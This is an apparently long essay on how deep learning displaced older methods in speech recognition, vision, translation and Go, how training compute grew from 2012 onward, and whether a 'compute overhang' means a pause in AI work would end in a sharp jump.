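A speech recogniser of the 2000s cut a recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long. It treated each speech sound as a short chain of states and searched for the sequence of states that best fitted the slices and formed likely words. A hidden Markov model guided the search by describing how likely one state was to follow another. A Gaussian mixture model, which described the typical sound of each state as a blend of bell curves, scored how well each slice fitted each state.

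The deep network replaced only the Gaussian mixture. A network estimates how probable each state is given the slice, while the search needs the reverse, so engineers divided the network's answer by how common the state is:

fit of slice to state ∝ P(state | slice) / P(state)

For example, the network might give one state a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3. If the first state occurs in 20% of all slices and the second in 1%, dividing each probability by its state's frequency gives 3 and 30, so the slice fits the second state ten times better. The rest of the recogniser stayed the same. The original recogniser was also used to label the network's training data, by working out which state each slice of transcribed speech belonged to.

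Researchers had tried shallow neural networks for speech recognition around 1990, but the gains were too small to displace Gaussian mixtures. In 2009 Hinton's group presented a network with up to eight hidden layers that recognised phones, the individual sounds of speech, in a small standard set of recordings. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) describes the network's results as only slightly better than those of the best single rival.

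Deep learning's first clear win came at Microsoft. *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* (Chang, 2011) recounts how George Dahl, a Toronto student who had trained deep networks before, arrived as an intern in June 2010. He and his colleagues trained one on 24 hours of spoken queries to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The network predicted hundreds of finely divided states, whereas earlier deep networks had predicted about thirty basic sounds. It got 69.6% of test sentences completely right, against 63.8% for a strong older system, making 16% fewer errors.

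Frank Seide of Microsoft's Asian laboratory heard about the work that October and tried the same method on more than 300 hours of Switchboard telephone calls. Training took about 20 days, and Seide tested a new version every few hours. Seide, Li and Yu reported in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011) that the share of wrongly transcribed words fell from 27.4% to 18.5%.

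In November 2012, researchers from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint review, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012). It compares deep neural networks to Gaussian mixture models on five speech recognition tasks. The last column of the table is calculated by division.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Error with Gaussian mixtures | Error with a deep network | Errors removed |
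|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0% (with more data) | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The most famous result, on Switchboard, was also the most favourable to the neural network. The baseline was a fairly simple recogniser that went through each recording once. The best Gaussian system in the comparison, which made repeated passes and was trained on 2,000 hours of speech, had a word error rate of 18.6%. The network only matched that system, but it used less than a sixth of the data and was much simpler.

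Companies moved quickly because they could keep most of their existing software. Microsoft announced its first product with deep-network speech recognition in June 2012 (Knies, 2012, *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*), and Google put a network into the Jelly Bean version of Android that summer (Vanhoucke, 2012, *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*). Jelly Bean made about 25% fewer voice errors than earlier versions, and Vanhoucke was surprised by the gain from "just changing the model" (ETCentric, 2013, *Google Improves Voice Recognition with Neural Algorithms*). The networks replaced the Gaussian mixture, which had been the industry's standard for thirty years (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015, *Google voice search*).

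Apple took longer to switch. 9to5Mac reports that Siri moved to neural networks for American users in late July 2014, almost three years after Seide's paper. LeCun's recollection that virtually every mobile recogniser had changed within eighteen months therefore slightly overstates the speed. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (June 2014) described deep networks as a central part of nearly all the best systems, about four years after the takeover began.

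### Vision

The ImageNet contest in computer vision is the clearest record of deep learning's spread in any field. Dotan and Milli count one deep-learning entry in 2012, AlexNet, and find that nearly all entries used deep learning by 2014. Most of the change happened in the first year. Russakovsky and colleagues report that 24 teams took part in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and that the vast majority used deep convolutional networks.

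Results from the ImageNet contest show that AlexNet was easy to copy. Of the 18 teams listed for classification in 2013, nine beat its 16.4% error. The Oxford group had an error of 27.0% in 2012 with older methods. It reached 15.2% in 2013 and 7.3% in 2014, when it used networks of up to 19 layers built on Caffe, a free software package from Berkeley.

The winning error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015, when Microsoft entered networks with up to 152 layers. AI Impacts gives 4.5% for 2015, but that is the error rate of a single network on the validation images, whereas the winning entry combined several networks. Both figures are below the practised human annotator's 5.1%.

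Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley, had been one of the sceptics. He recalls telling Hinton that vision researchers would be convinced only by results on the real-world datasets they used. Malik was at the Florence workshop in October 2012 when the Toronto team's results were presented, and remembers that everyone was impressed but argued about how general the results were. They questioned whether the success would carry over from naming a photograph to detecting the objects in it, and whether it was fragile or other groups could repeat it. Some also worried that training might get stuck in a poor local minimum.

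Malik and three Berkeley colleagues took up the first question. A detection program has to draw a box around each object as well as name it, and progress on the PASCAL VOC test had been slow from 2010 to 2012. Their paper, *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013), introduced a system called R-CNN, which works in four steps.

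1. An existing program proposes about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain an object.
2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to 227 by 227 pixels.
3. A copy of AlexNet turns each region into a list of 4,096 numbers.
4. A support vector machine for each category scores the list, and R-CNN discards boxes that overlap too much with a higher-scoring one.

PASCAL VOC's training set had fewer than 6,000 fully annotated images, too few to train such a network from scratch. So Girshick and colleagues first trained theirs on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs and then adjusted it on PASCAL VOC. The adjustment alone added 8 points to the score.

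That score is mean average precision. For each category, the detector ranks its boxes by confidence. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found. Average precision summarises precision across levels of recall as lower-ranked boxes are included, and the final score is its mean over all categories. On the 2010 test, R-CNN scored 53.7%. An older system that used the same program to propose regions scored 35.1%, and the best earlier result in the comparison was 40.4%.

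That settled the question of detection, and the many good ImageNet entries showed that others could repeat the result. Nobody proved that training would avoid poor local minima, but it kept working in practice. Malik writes that the evidence was clear within a year or two.

Detection lagged behind classification by about a year. Most of the teams in ImageNet's first detection contest, in 2013, used convolutional networks somewhere in their systems, but the winner, from Amsterdam, relied mainly on hand-designed features. Scores ranged from 1.0% to 22.6%. R-CNN later reached 31.4% on the same task. Girshick and colleagues released their code, and in 2014 eight of the 14 teams listed for detection named R-CNN as a key reference.

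### Translation

The translation programs of the 2000s broke a sentence into phrases, looked up likely translations in a huge table learned from existing texts, and arranged the pieces into the most fluent order. Adding a neural network to one of these programs helped but left its other weaknesses in place, and the large gains came from replacing the whole program.

In 2014 Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google did this with a sequence-to-sequence model. One network, the encoder, reads the source sentence and turns it into numbers. Another, the decoder, produces the translation a word at a time, and the probability of the translation is the product of the probabilities of its words:

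P(translation | source) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | word 1, source) × …

Both were LSTM networks, a 1997 design for sequences. The encoder had to compress each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, which is hard for a long sentence.

The same month, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio in Montreal proposed attention, which lets the decoder use every source word each time it produces a new word. A small network first gives each source word a score. The model turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, as AlexNet's last layer turned scores into probabilities, and uses the weights to average the numbers that represent the source words. If three source words score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the decoder draws mostly on the first word.

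These neural translation models were promising but not yet better for practical use. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) lists three reasons: they were slow to train and run, handled rare words badly, and sometimes left out part of a sentence.

Judging by WMT, an annual translation contest, neural systems took over machine translation in about a year, or three years counting from the first sequence-to-sequence models. Only one purely neural system entered in 2015, and it was competitive. Neural systems won for most language pairs in 2016, and almost all the entries were neural in 2017.

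Google began using its neural system for Chinese to English in September 2016, and by mid-November the system handled eight languages to and from English. It split rare words into common pieces, such as "feud" into "fe" and "ud", and penalised translations that skipped part of the source. Google's own chips, called Tensor Processing Units, sped up translation.

Wu and colleagues report that their neural system made 60% fewer translation errors than Google's phrase-based system. The figure is the share of the ratings gap between the old system and human translators that the new one closed, not a count of mistakes. People rated each translation from 0 to 6, and the test used isolated, simple sentences, which are easier to translate than whole documents. Human ratings were still more informative than BLEU, the usual automatic score, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation.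 When the team trained the system further to raise its BLEU score, it rose, but people did not prefer the results.

### Games

In December 2013 DeepMind described a network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen alone. It used Q-learning, a method from 1989, to estimate the total future score that each joystick move would bring. After every move, training nudged the estimate towards

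reward received + 0.99 × highest estimate for the next screen.

If a move earns 1 point and the best next move is worth an estimated 10, the training target is 10.9. DeepMind trained its network on stored moments of play in random order, an idea from the early 1990s, so that it did not learn only from the last few seconds of play.

The network beat earlier learning programs on six of seven games and a human expert on three. By February 2015, an improved version had played 49 games, beating the best earlier learning programs on 43 and reaching at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29. It made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to do many things right before earning any points.

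It is less clear how much of this depended on depth. Later in 2015, a group that included Michael Bowling, one of the creators of the Atari test, got competitive scores with a single layer of weights on top of fixed features. They had designed those features by studying why DeepMind's network worked.

Go was a more famous challenge. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, and nobody could write a good formula for judging who was ahead. From 2006 the best programs worked around this with Monte Carlo tree search, playing thousands of quick, partly random games from a position and concentrating on the moves that won most often.

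In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and the size of this handicap gives a rough measure of programs' progress. In 2008 MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap, and in 2013 Crazy Stone did so with four. At that rate, a little over one stone a year, programs would have been ready to play professionals without a handicap around the end of 2016. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that beating a top player might take ten years.

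DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. It was about a year ahead of a trend based on two games, and about eight years ahead of Coulom's guess. Even on a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of convolutional network. One suggested a few good moves, after training on about 30 million positions from strong amateurs' games on an internet Go server. The other estimated who was winning, after training on games AlphaGo played against itself. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games but an enormous amount of training compute. By March 2017, when Tencent's Fine Art won the main computer Go tournament in Tokyo, the leading programs all used deep networks.

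Deep learning took longer to take over chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional program, in December 2017, but Stockfish didn't adopt a neural network until 2020. The network was small enough to run fast on an ordinary processor, and it replaced most of Stockfish's hand-written rules for judging positions.

### Why the pace differed

All four fields already had standard tests before deep learning took over. Switchboard, PASCAL VOC, WMT and the Atari collection let newcomers compare their results with years of earlier work, so arguments about the new methods were short. Speech, translation and Go also had large stocks of examples, while vision had ImageNet, which Li's team had paid for.

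Speech took the longest by this measure, although its technical change was the easiest because engineers only had to swap one component. It was the first field to change, and Dahl's team had to work out a method with few experienced people and little suitable software. Having only one component to swap helped more with getting the result into products, which took Microsoft and Google about two years.

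Fields that took up deep learning later could borrow tools and people from those that had started earlier. Sutskever went from ImageNet to translation, and later worked on AlphaGo. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reported that deep networks had "levelled the playing field", and that several groups could easily reach word error rates of 12 to 14% on Switchboard with much simpler systems than before. *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2016) asked whether speech expertise was still necessary now that neural-network toolkits were so easy to get.

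Dotan and Milli object to treating adoption as proof of merit. When researchers commit to a type of model, they build tools for it and choose tests that suit it. Deep learning does best with plenty of data and computing power, so its supporters came to prefer tests that allowed plenty of both. This probably sped up the takeover after 2012, but it cannot explain the early wins on Switchboard and PASCAL VOC, since other researchers had designed both tests for older methods.

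### Where deep learning was slow

Robots began using deep networks to see soon after 2012, but using them to control movement took much longer. People had uploaded billions of photographs but no records of how a robot's joints should move. Google needed 13 robots and 17 months to collect about 130,000 demonstrations for a system it described in 2022. As of 2026, large networks that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements are the leading approach in research on robot arms and hands, but most factory robots still repeat programmed motions.

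Deep learning has also struggled with tables, such as a bank's records of its customers. A column of incomes and a column of postcodes have little in common, and what a network learns from one company's table may be useless for another's. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared methods on 45 datasets and found that ensembles of decision trees, which split the data with yes-or-no questions, still beat deep networks on medium-sized tables. In 2025 a group based in Freiburg published TabPFN, a network trained on millions of artificial tables. It beat carefully tuned trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. As of 2026 such networks are among the best methods for small tables, while trees remain a standard choice for large ones.

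### Old stock and new inventions

The first big gains in speech came almost entirely from chips, data and ideas that already existed. The recordings were twenty years old, the GPUs came from the games market and the main method was backpropagation. Pretraining was newer, dating from 2006, but Hinton and colleagues found that it lowered the error on Switchboard by less than one percentage point.

Later gains in speech relied more on new designs. On an older Switchboard test, for which the 2011 network's word error was 16.1%, IBM reached 8.0% in 2015 and 6.6% in 2016. It combined LSTM networks with very deep convolutional ones and trained on more data. (Microsoft claimed in 2016 to have matched human transcribers. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), from IBM, disputes this, partly because many of the test speakers also appear in the training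 data.)

In vision, the winning detection score rose by 21.3 points, from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues tested the same systems with and without the additional training images, and found that each addition raised scores by about 1 to 4 points. By this rough comparison, most of the rise came from better methods, which included wider use of AlexNet's design as well as newer ideas.

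Residual connections, the shortcuts that had no effect in the 1980s, are the clearest case of a method that mattered only after 2012. They add a layer's input to its output, so it computes x + f(x) instead of f(x). If f has a slope of 0.1, ten ordinary layers shrink the training signal to a ten-billionth of its size, while ten residual layers multiply it by 1.1 each, increasing it to about 2.6 times its size. In Google's translation system, plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight. With residual connections, the system used eight layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder.

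Translation depended most on new ideas. The parallel texts and LSTM already existed, but attention was new. Training Google's system also took about ten copies of the model, each spread over eight GPUs. For Go, DeepMind combined existing tree search methods, game records and convolutional networks with a new way of judging positions.

| Field | First clear win | Near-universal use | Time taken | In stock by 2012 | Added later |
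|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 2010, Bing voice search | By mid-2014 | About 4 years | Transcribed speech, GPUs, the rest of the recogniser | Deeper and combined networks |
| Vision | 2012, ImageNet | 2014 | 2 years | ImageNet, GPUs, convolutional networks | R-CNN, residual connections |
| Translation | 2016, WMT | 2017 | 1 year | Parallel texts, LSTM | Sequence-to-sequence models, attention |
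| Go | 2015, match against Fan Hui | Early 2017 | About 1½ years | Game records, tree search, convolutional networks | Networks that judge positions, trained by self-play |

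## Did the surge in training compute from 2012 to 2018 use up a stock?

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used more than 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet had five years earlier. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the analysis that also estimated AlexNet's compute, found that the largest training runs had doubled in size every 3.4 months since 2012. At the older pace of one doubling every two years, they would have grown only sevenfold. (The original wording, which AI Impacts preserves, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with 18 months, which would have meant a twelvefold rise.)

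This looks like the catch-up phase of the toy model, after which growth slows to the pace of new chips. Knowing what the 300,000-fold rise consisted of helps us tell whether growth also slowed to that pace after 2018.

### From two GPUs to thousands of chips

According to OpenAI, training runs used one to eight GPUs in the early years, and the large runs of 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs, each several times faster than AlexNet's. In 2016 and 2017 researchers found new ways to divide the work between chips. They also had Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and faster connections between chips.

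The table uses the hardware that OpenAI lists for each run. The last two columns are calculated by multiplication, using OpenAI's assumption that the chips ran at a third of their top speed (half for Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech recogniser).

| Training run | Chips | Days | Top speed per chip (trillion operations a second) | Petaflop/s-days | Multiple of AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 2 | 5.5 | 1.58 | 0.0057 | 1 |
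| Google's sequence-to-sequence translator (2014) | 8 | 10 | 3.5 | 0.092 | 16 |
| Oxford's ImageNet network (2014) | 4 | 15 | 5.1 | 0.10 | 18 |
| Deep Speech 2 (2015) | 16 | 5 | 6 | 0.24 | 42 |
| Xception, a Google image network (2016) | 60 | 30 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 880 |
| Neural Architecture Search (2016) | 800 | 28 | 4.2 | 31 | 5,400 |

AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, or about 1,700 petaflop/s-days. Neural Architecture Search, a Google project, was an unusual training run because a program trained 12,800 small networks and compared them to look for a good network design. Each network used only about a third as much compute as AlexNet.

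### Where the 300,000-fold rise came from

Training compute grew about 300,000-fold over this period, while ordinary chip progress would have delivered a sevenfold increase. The remaining factor of about 43,000 must have come from chips better suited to training, more chips, and longer training runs.

AlphaGo Zero's main training run lasted about 40 days, 7.3 times as long as AlexNet's. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) lists 19 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and 125 trillion for a V100 of early 2018, which are 12 and 79 times the speed of AlexNet's cards. A middle value of 30 is a reasonable guess for AlphaGo Zero's chips. Ordinary progress accounts for a factor of seven, which leaves a factor of 4.3 for chips that suited neural networks better. Much of this came from using 16 bits per number instead of 32, which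 lets a chip do more operations at once. OpenAI counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

The rest of the increase must have come from using more chips, with the number rising about 1,400-fold, from 2 to roughly 2,700. The final number could be as low as 1,000 if the chips were as fast as a V100, or as high as 7,000 if they were as slow as a P100.

Money paid for the extra chips and days, so it isn't a further factor, but it can be estimated separately. Cottier and colleagues measure the hardware cost of a training run by how much value the hardware loses during the run. Hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year as better chips arrive, or a little under 0.09% a day. Gwern put the price of Krizhevsky's whole computer at about $1,500, so AlexNet's final run used up about $7 of hardware. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a TPU cost Google about $5,000, or about $10,000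 with servers and networking. At the higher price, 2,700 of them would have cost $27 million and lost nearly $1 million in value in 40 days.

Spending on a single run therefore rose about 130,000-fold, while a dollar bought only two or three times as much training as before. Krizhevsky had used mass-market gaming cards, which were very cheap for their speed, while AlphaGo Zero ran on data-centre equipment. Thompson and colleagues argue that across deep learning, most of the growth in compute after the switch to GPUs came from running more machines for longer, which raises the cost almost in proportion to the compute.

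The dollar figures are very rough. Cottier and colleagues say their estimates for TPU-trained systems are accurate only to within a factor of about five. OpenAI believed in 2018 that the hardware behind the largest runs had cost only "single digit millions", while Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero, apparently based on the prices Google charged outside customers. Even OpenAI's figure implies that spending rose more than 10,000-fold.

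### Idle chips and missing methods

Much of this computing power was already on sale in 2012. Oak Ridge finished its Titan supercomputer that autumn, with 18,000 GPUs from the same family as the K20. At a third of the peak speed OpenAI lists for the K20, they could have done about 830 petaflop/s-days of arithmetic in 40 days, or about half of AlphaGo Zero's training. The money existed too, since $1 million for a promising training run would have been small next to the $44 million Google paid for DNNresearch.

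But nobody in 2012 knew how to use 18,000 GPUs to train one network well. The usual method, data parallelism, gives each GPU a copy of the network and its own share of every batch of examples. The GPUs then average their results and all make the same adjustment to the weights. AlexNet's batches had 128 examples each, so this method could have used at most 128 GPUs.

Larger batches let training use more GPUs but soon bring diminishing returns. The random error in the direction of each adjustment shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a batch 100 times larger makes the direction only ten times more precise. Each pass through the data also yields a hundredth as many adjustments. Making each adjustment larger compensates for some of this, but adjustments that are too large increase the model's error. OpenAI says these diminishing returns limited the value of larger runs between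 2014 and 2016.

Researchers got past this limit partly by learning to train with very large batches and partly by choosing problems that are easier to split across chips. The 12,800 networks in Neural Architecture Search could be trained separately. AlphaGo Zero used expert iteration, in which a network suggests moves, a tree search improves on them by looking ahead, and the network learns to imitate the improved moves. Thousands of chips could play separate games at once and needed only an occasional copy of the latest weights.

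If the methods of the early years could use at most 100 chips well, the whole rise divides as follows.

| Source of growth | Factor | Doublings | Available in 2012? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chip progress | 7 | 2.8 | No, it arrived year by year |
| 40 days of training instead of 5.5 | 7.3 | 2.9 | Yes |
| 100 chips instead of 2 | 50 | 5.6 | Yes |
| 2,700 chips instead of 100 | 27 | 4.8 | The chips were, but not the methods |
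| Chips better suited to neural networks | 4.3 | 2.1 | No |

By this count, the one-time catch-up multiplied training compute by about 365, which accounts for 8.5 of the 18 doublings. New methods and better-suited chips multiplied it by nearly 120. Neither was left over from the neural-network winter. Google designed its TPUs because neural networks had become useful to it.

The size of the catch-up depends heavily on which chips count as part of the stock. With a limit of eight GPUs, as in most work before 2014, it shrinks to a factor of about 30. If idle chips count even when nobody knew how to use them together, it grows to about 10,000.

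### One trend or two?

OpenAI's trend was based on 15 systems. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 and found that training compute for most of the notable systems doubled every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. They also identified a separate group of very large models, which began with AlphaGo in late 2015 and used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the others. Training compute in this group doubled more slowly, about every ten months.

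The two studies differ less than they appear to. For the years that OpenAI covered, Sevilla and colleagues get a doubling time of 3.7 months with all systems included and 4.5 months without the very large ones. OpenAI's figure was about right for its period, but part of the rise it measured was a jump from ordinary projects to unusually large ones. Over the 61 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, compute would rise 12,000-fold with a doubling time of 4.5 months and 1,700-fold with one of 5.7 months. The remaining factor of 25 to 180 is due to AlphaGo Zero using more compute than ordinary systems.

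Sevilla and colleagues think the lead is due to a sharp change in funding, as large companies had started paying for showpiece projects. They are not confident that the very large models are a distinct group, because they picked these models out by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced the selection.

Such a jump happens only once, and growth in the largest training runs stalled soon afterwards. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) found that the compute used in the largest run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Staying on the 2012–2018 trend would have required a run about 100 times larger than GPT-3's, costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

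That is roughly what an exhausted stock should look like, but other evidence suggests the stock had not run out. Outside the group of very large models, training compute kept doubling every 4.2 months from the end of 2017 to early 2022, slightly faster than before. AlphaGo Zero, which set the record, was also unusual because it was a publicity success as well as an experiment, much as Deep Blue had been for IBM. Estimates cited by Sevilla and colleagues put its cost at $35 million, about eight times the $4.6 million for GPT-3, and for a few years nobody wanted to spend that much on one run again. They also suggest the global chip shortage as an explanation, but it began only in 2020 and cannot account for the first two years.

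### Forecasts of a slowdown

By 2022 several analysts expected growth in training compute to slow permanently. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), priced the 3.4-month doubling trend at Google's rental rate of about $450 per petaflop/s-day. A training run on the trend would have cost $450 million by the end of 2021, as much as the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and more than US gross domestic product by June 2026. If the price of computing halved every two years, the last date would be delayed only until May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, if it hadn't already.

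Lohn and Musser also projected that by the end of 2025, a single model on the trend would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Large models had also become too big for a single chip. Microsoft and Nvidia had to spread each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model they announced in 2021, over 280 GPUs, and the traffic between chips threatened to slow training. Lohn and Musser expected future progress to depend much more on better algorithms and more specialised applications.

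Thompson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing image recognition systems on ImageNet. They found that the compute needed grew with about the 12.5th power of performance, so halving the error took nearly 6,000 (2^12.5) times as much compute, with a 95% range of roughly 1,500 to 17,500. Cutting the error from 9% to 5% would have cost around a billion dollars. They expected progress to stall unless researchers found far more efficient methods.

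Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) also predicted a slowdown. Spending on the final training runs of 124 notable systems had grown about threefold a year since 2009, but the report's best estimate was that the cost of the most expensive run would rise by only about 60% a year after 2025.

### What happened after 2020

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026. The total rise is about 10,000-fold. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2010 to 2022, or 4.3-fold growth a year. Their sample covers notable systems of every kind, while the *Trends in AI* figures cover only the largest language models, but there is no sign of growth falling back to a doubling every two years. Epoch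 AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which used an earlier and larger sample, gave a rate of four- to fivefold a year.

Lohn and Musser were right about the trend they tested. A 3.4-month doubling means nearly twelvefold growth a year, and nobody has kept that up. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware and energy for the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million, compared with $13 billion on the trend line. But the slower growth was still far faster than chip progress. Lohn and Musser had also expected AI companies to turn away from large training runs, and the companies didn't.

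According to Epoch AI, training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in training compute by this leaves about 1.4-fold a year from improvements in compute per dollar. That is consistent with Epoch AI's separate estimate that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. Over the whole 10,000-fold rise in compute, spending grew about 1,300-fold and compute per dollar about eightfold, so spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

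Existing budgets could not have covered this. In 2018 OpenAI thought the hardware for the largest training runs had cost a few million dollars, but Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. Spending rose after AI systems produced results. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, in the surge that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that rapid growth in revenue and funding let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole.

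### Catch-up and new money

The surge in training compute from 2012 to 2017 drew on a stock. In the middle estimate, catch-up supplied a little under half of the doublings, ordinary chip progress about 15%, and new methods and chips the rest. The stall in record training runs after AlphaGo Zero is the clearest sign that the easiest gains had run out.

Training compute has grown since 2020 mainly because of new investment, but part of the growth has come from two sources that cannot continue indefinitely. First, the largest runs are using a rising share of the world's AI chips, since their compute is growing faster than the supply of chips. Second, training runs are getting longer. Epoch AI finds that training time for the leading language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020, and that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in compute since 2018.

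A run can be too long because a developer who starts later gets better chips and methods. In Epoch AI's estimate, methods improve about threefold a year and chip value 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold together. For a run that has to finish on a fixed date, the useful result is proportional to

T × 4.05^(−T),

where T is its length in years. Starting earlier increases the first term but ties the developer to older technology, which shrinks the second. The product is largest when T = 1 / ln 4.05, or about 8.6 months. On the current trend, training runs will reach that length around 2027, and after that developers will need more chips, or faster ones, to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

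## Does this history show that a stall ends in a sharp jump?

Many people expect that if work on AI stalls while chips keep improving, it will resume with a sharp jump, because developers could immediately use the computing power that became available during the stall. They mostly raise this as an objection to pausing AI development. The neural-network winter seems to support this view, since AlexNet put image recognition several years ahead of its trend after neural networks had long been neglected.

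### From Bostrom to OpenAI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives his model:

rate of improvement in intelligence = effort / resistance

If effort stays constant and resistance falls from 10 to 1, progress becomes ten times faster. Bostrom gave several reasons why resistance might be low once a machine reached human level. Researchers might find a last key insight after everything else was ready. The machine could quickly absorb what people had already written, and its owners could make the project many times larger just by buying hardware.

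A comment under the guide makes a good objection to the last two reasons. Researchers can train a machine on internet data or buy more chips before it reaches human level, so they would probably have done both along the way. Language model developers have since done so. Another comment says that cases of a last key insight seem rare on a large scale, and that the same argument would apply to any project.

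In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the argument in terms of timing. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, and recommends a gradual transition so that people and institutions can adapt. A passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a forum discussion of the essay, adds that reaching AGI soon would probably make the takeoff slower because there would be "less of a compute overhang". (Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from the first AGI to much more powerful systems.)

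*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out this reasoning, though its two writers are outsiders who do not fully accept it. On this view, safety researchers and governments learn most once very powerful systems exist, so a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. A moratorium on large training runs would let unused computing power build up and make the takeoff faster, so using the available chips now could be safer. One reader estimated that a six-month pause would gain six months at today's level of AI but lose three months later, at a more dangerous level.

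Other readers doubted that a company can choose the speed of takeoff. Some suspected that Altman was justifying what he wanted to do anyway, since he was also raising money for chip factories, which would add to the overhang. Readers also disagreed about what "overhang" meant. One reader said there would be a large overhang if AGI arrived soon, because developers would still have plenty of room to buy more chips. Altman apparently meant the improvement in chips that would build up during a delay.

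Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by driving work underground or into the military, but neither danger depends on a store of chips.

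### Several hundred graphs

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for the same pattern in other technologies. He used 21 case studies from the group's work on sudden progress and a database of 135 technologies that mostly records costs and production over time. He searched several hundred graphs for steady growth followed by a pause and then rapid growth back to the old trend. He then asked whether something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had caused the pause, and whether better inputs had caused the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

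He found one pause caused by outside events that was followed by faster growth, in the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 when war broke out. John Cobb set a new record of 394 miles an hour in 1947, but significant progress did not resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car took the record for the first time. Jet cars reached 407 miles an hour that year and 601 in 1965. The record still fell slightly short of the prewar trend, and then progress paused again.

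Air forces and airlines had paid for the jet engines, much as gamers later paid for GPUs. Private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. Heninger notes that few people had much reason to build such cars, and that if the technology had been more important, somebody might have used a jet engine in it sooner.

The war is a weak explanation for most of this pause, since it ended in 1945. For the next thirteen years record-breakers were waiting for a better engine. Suitable engines then went on sale, but for another five years no one set a record with one. That five-year delay resembles the three years between ImageNet's release and AlexNet.

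Optical fibre came closest to the expected curve, with growth, a pause and a rapid return to the old trend, but the technology's own difficulties caused the pause. Most new generations of fibre needed one important change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived later and brought faster growth. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast periods, as each design reached its limits and a new one replaced it.

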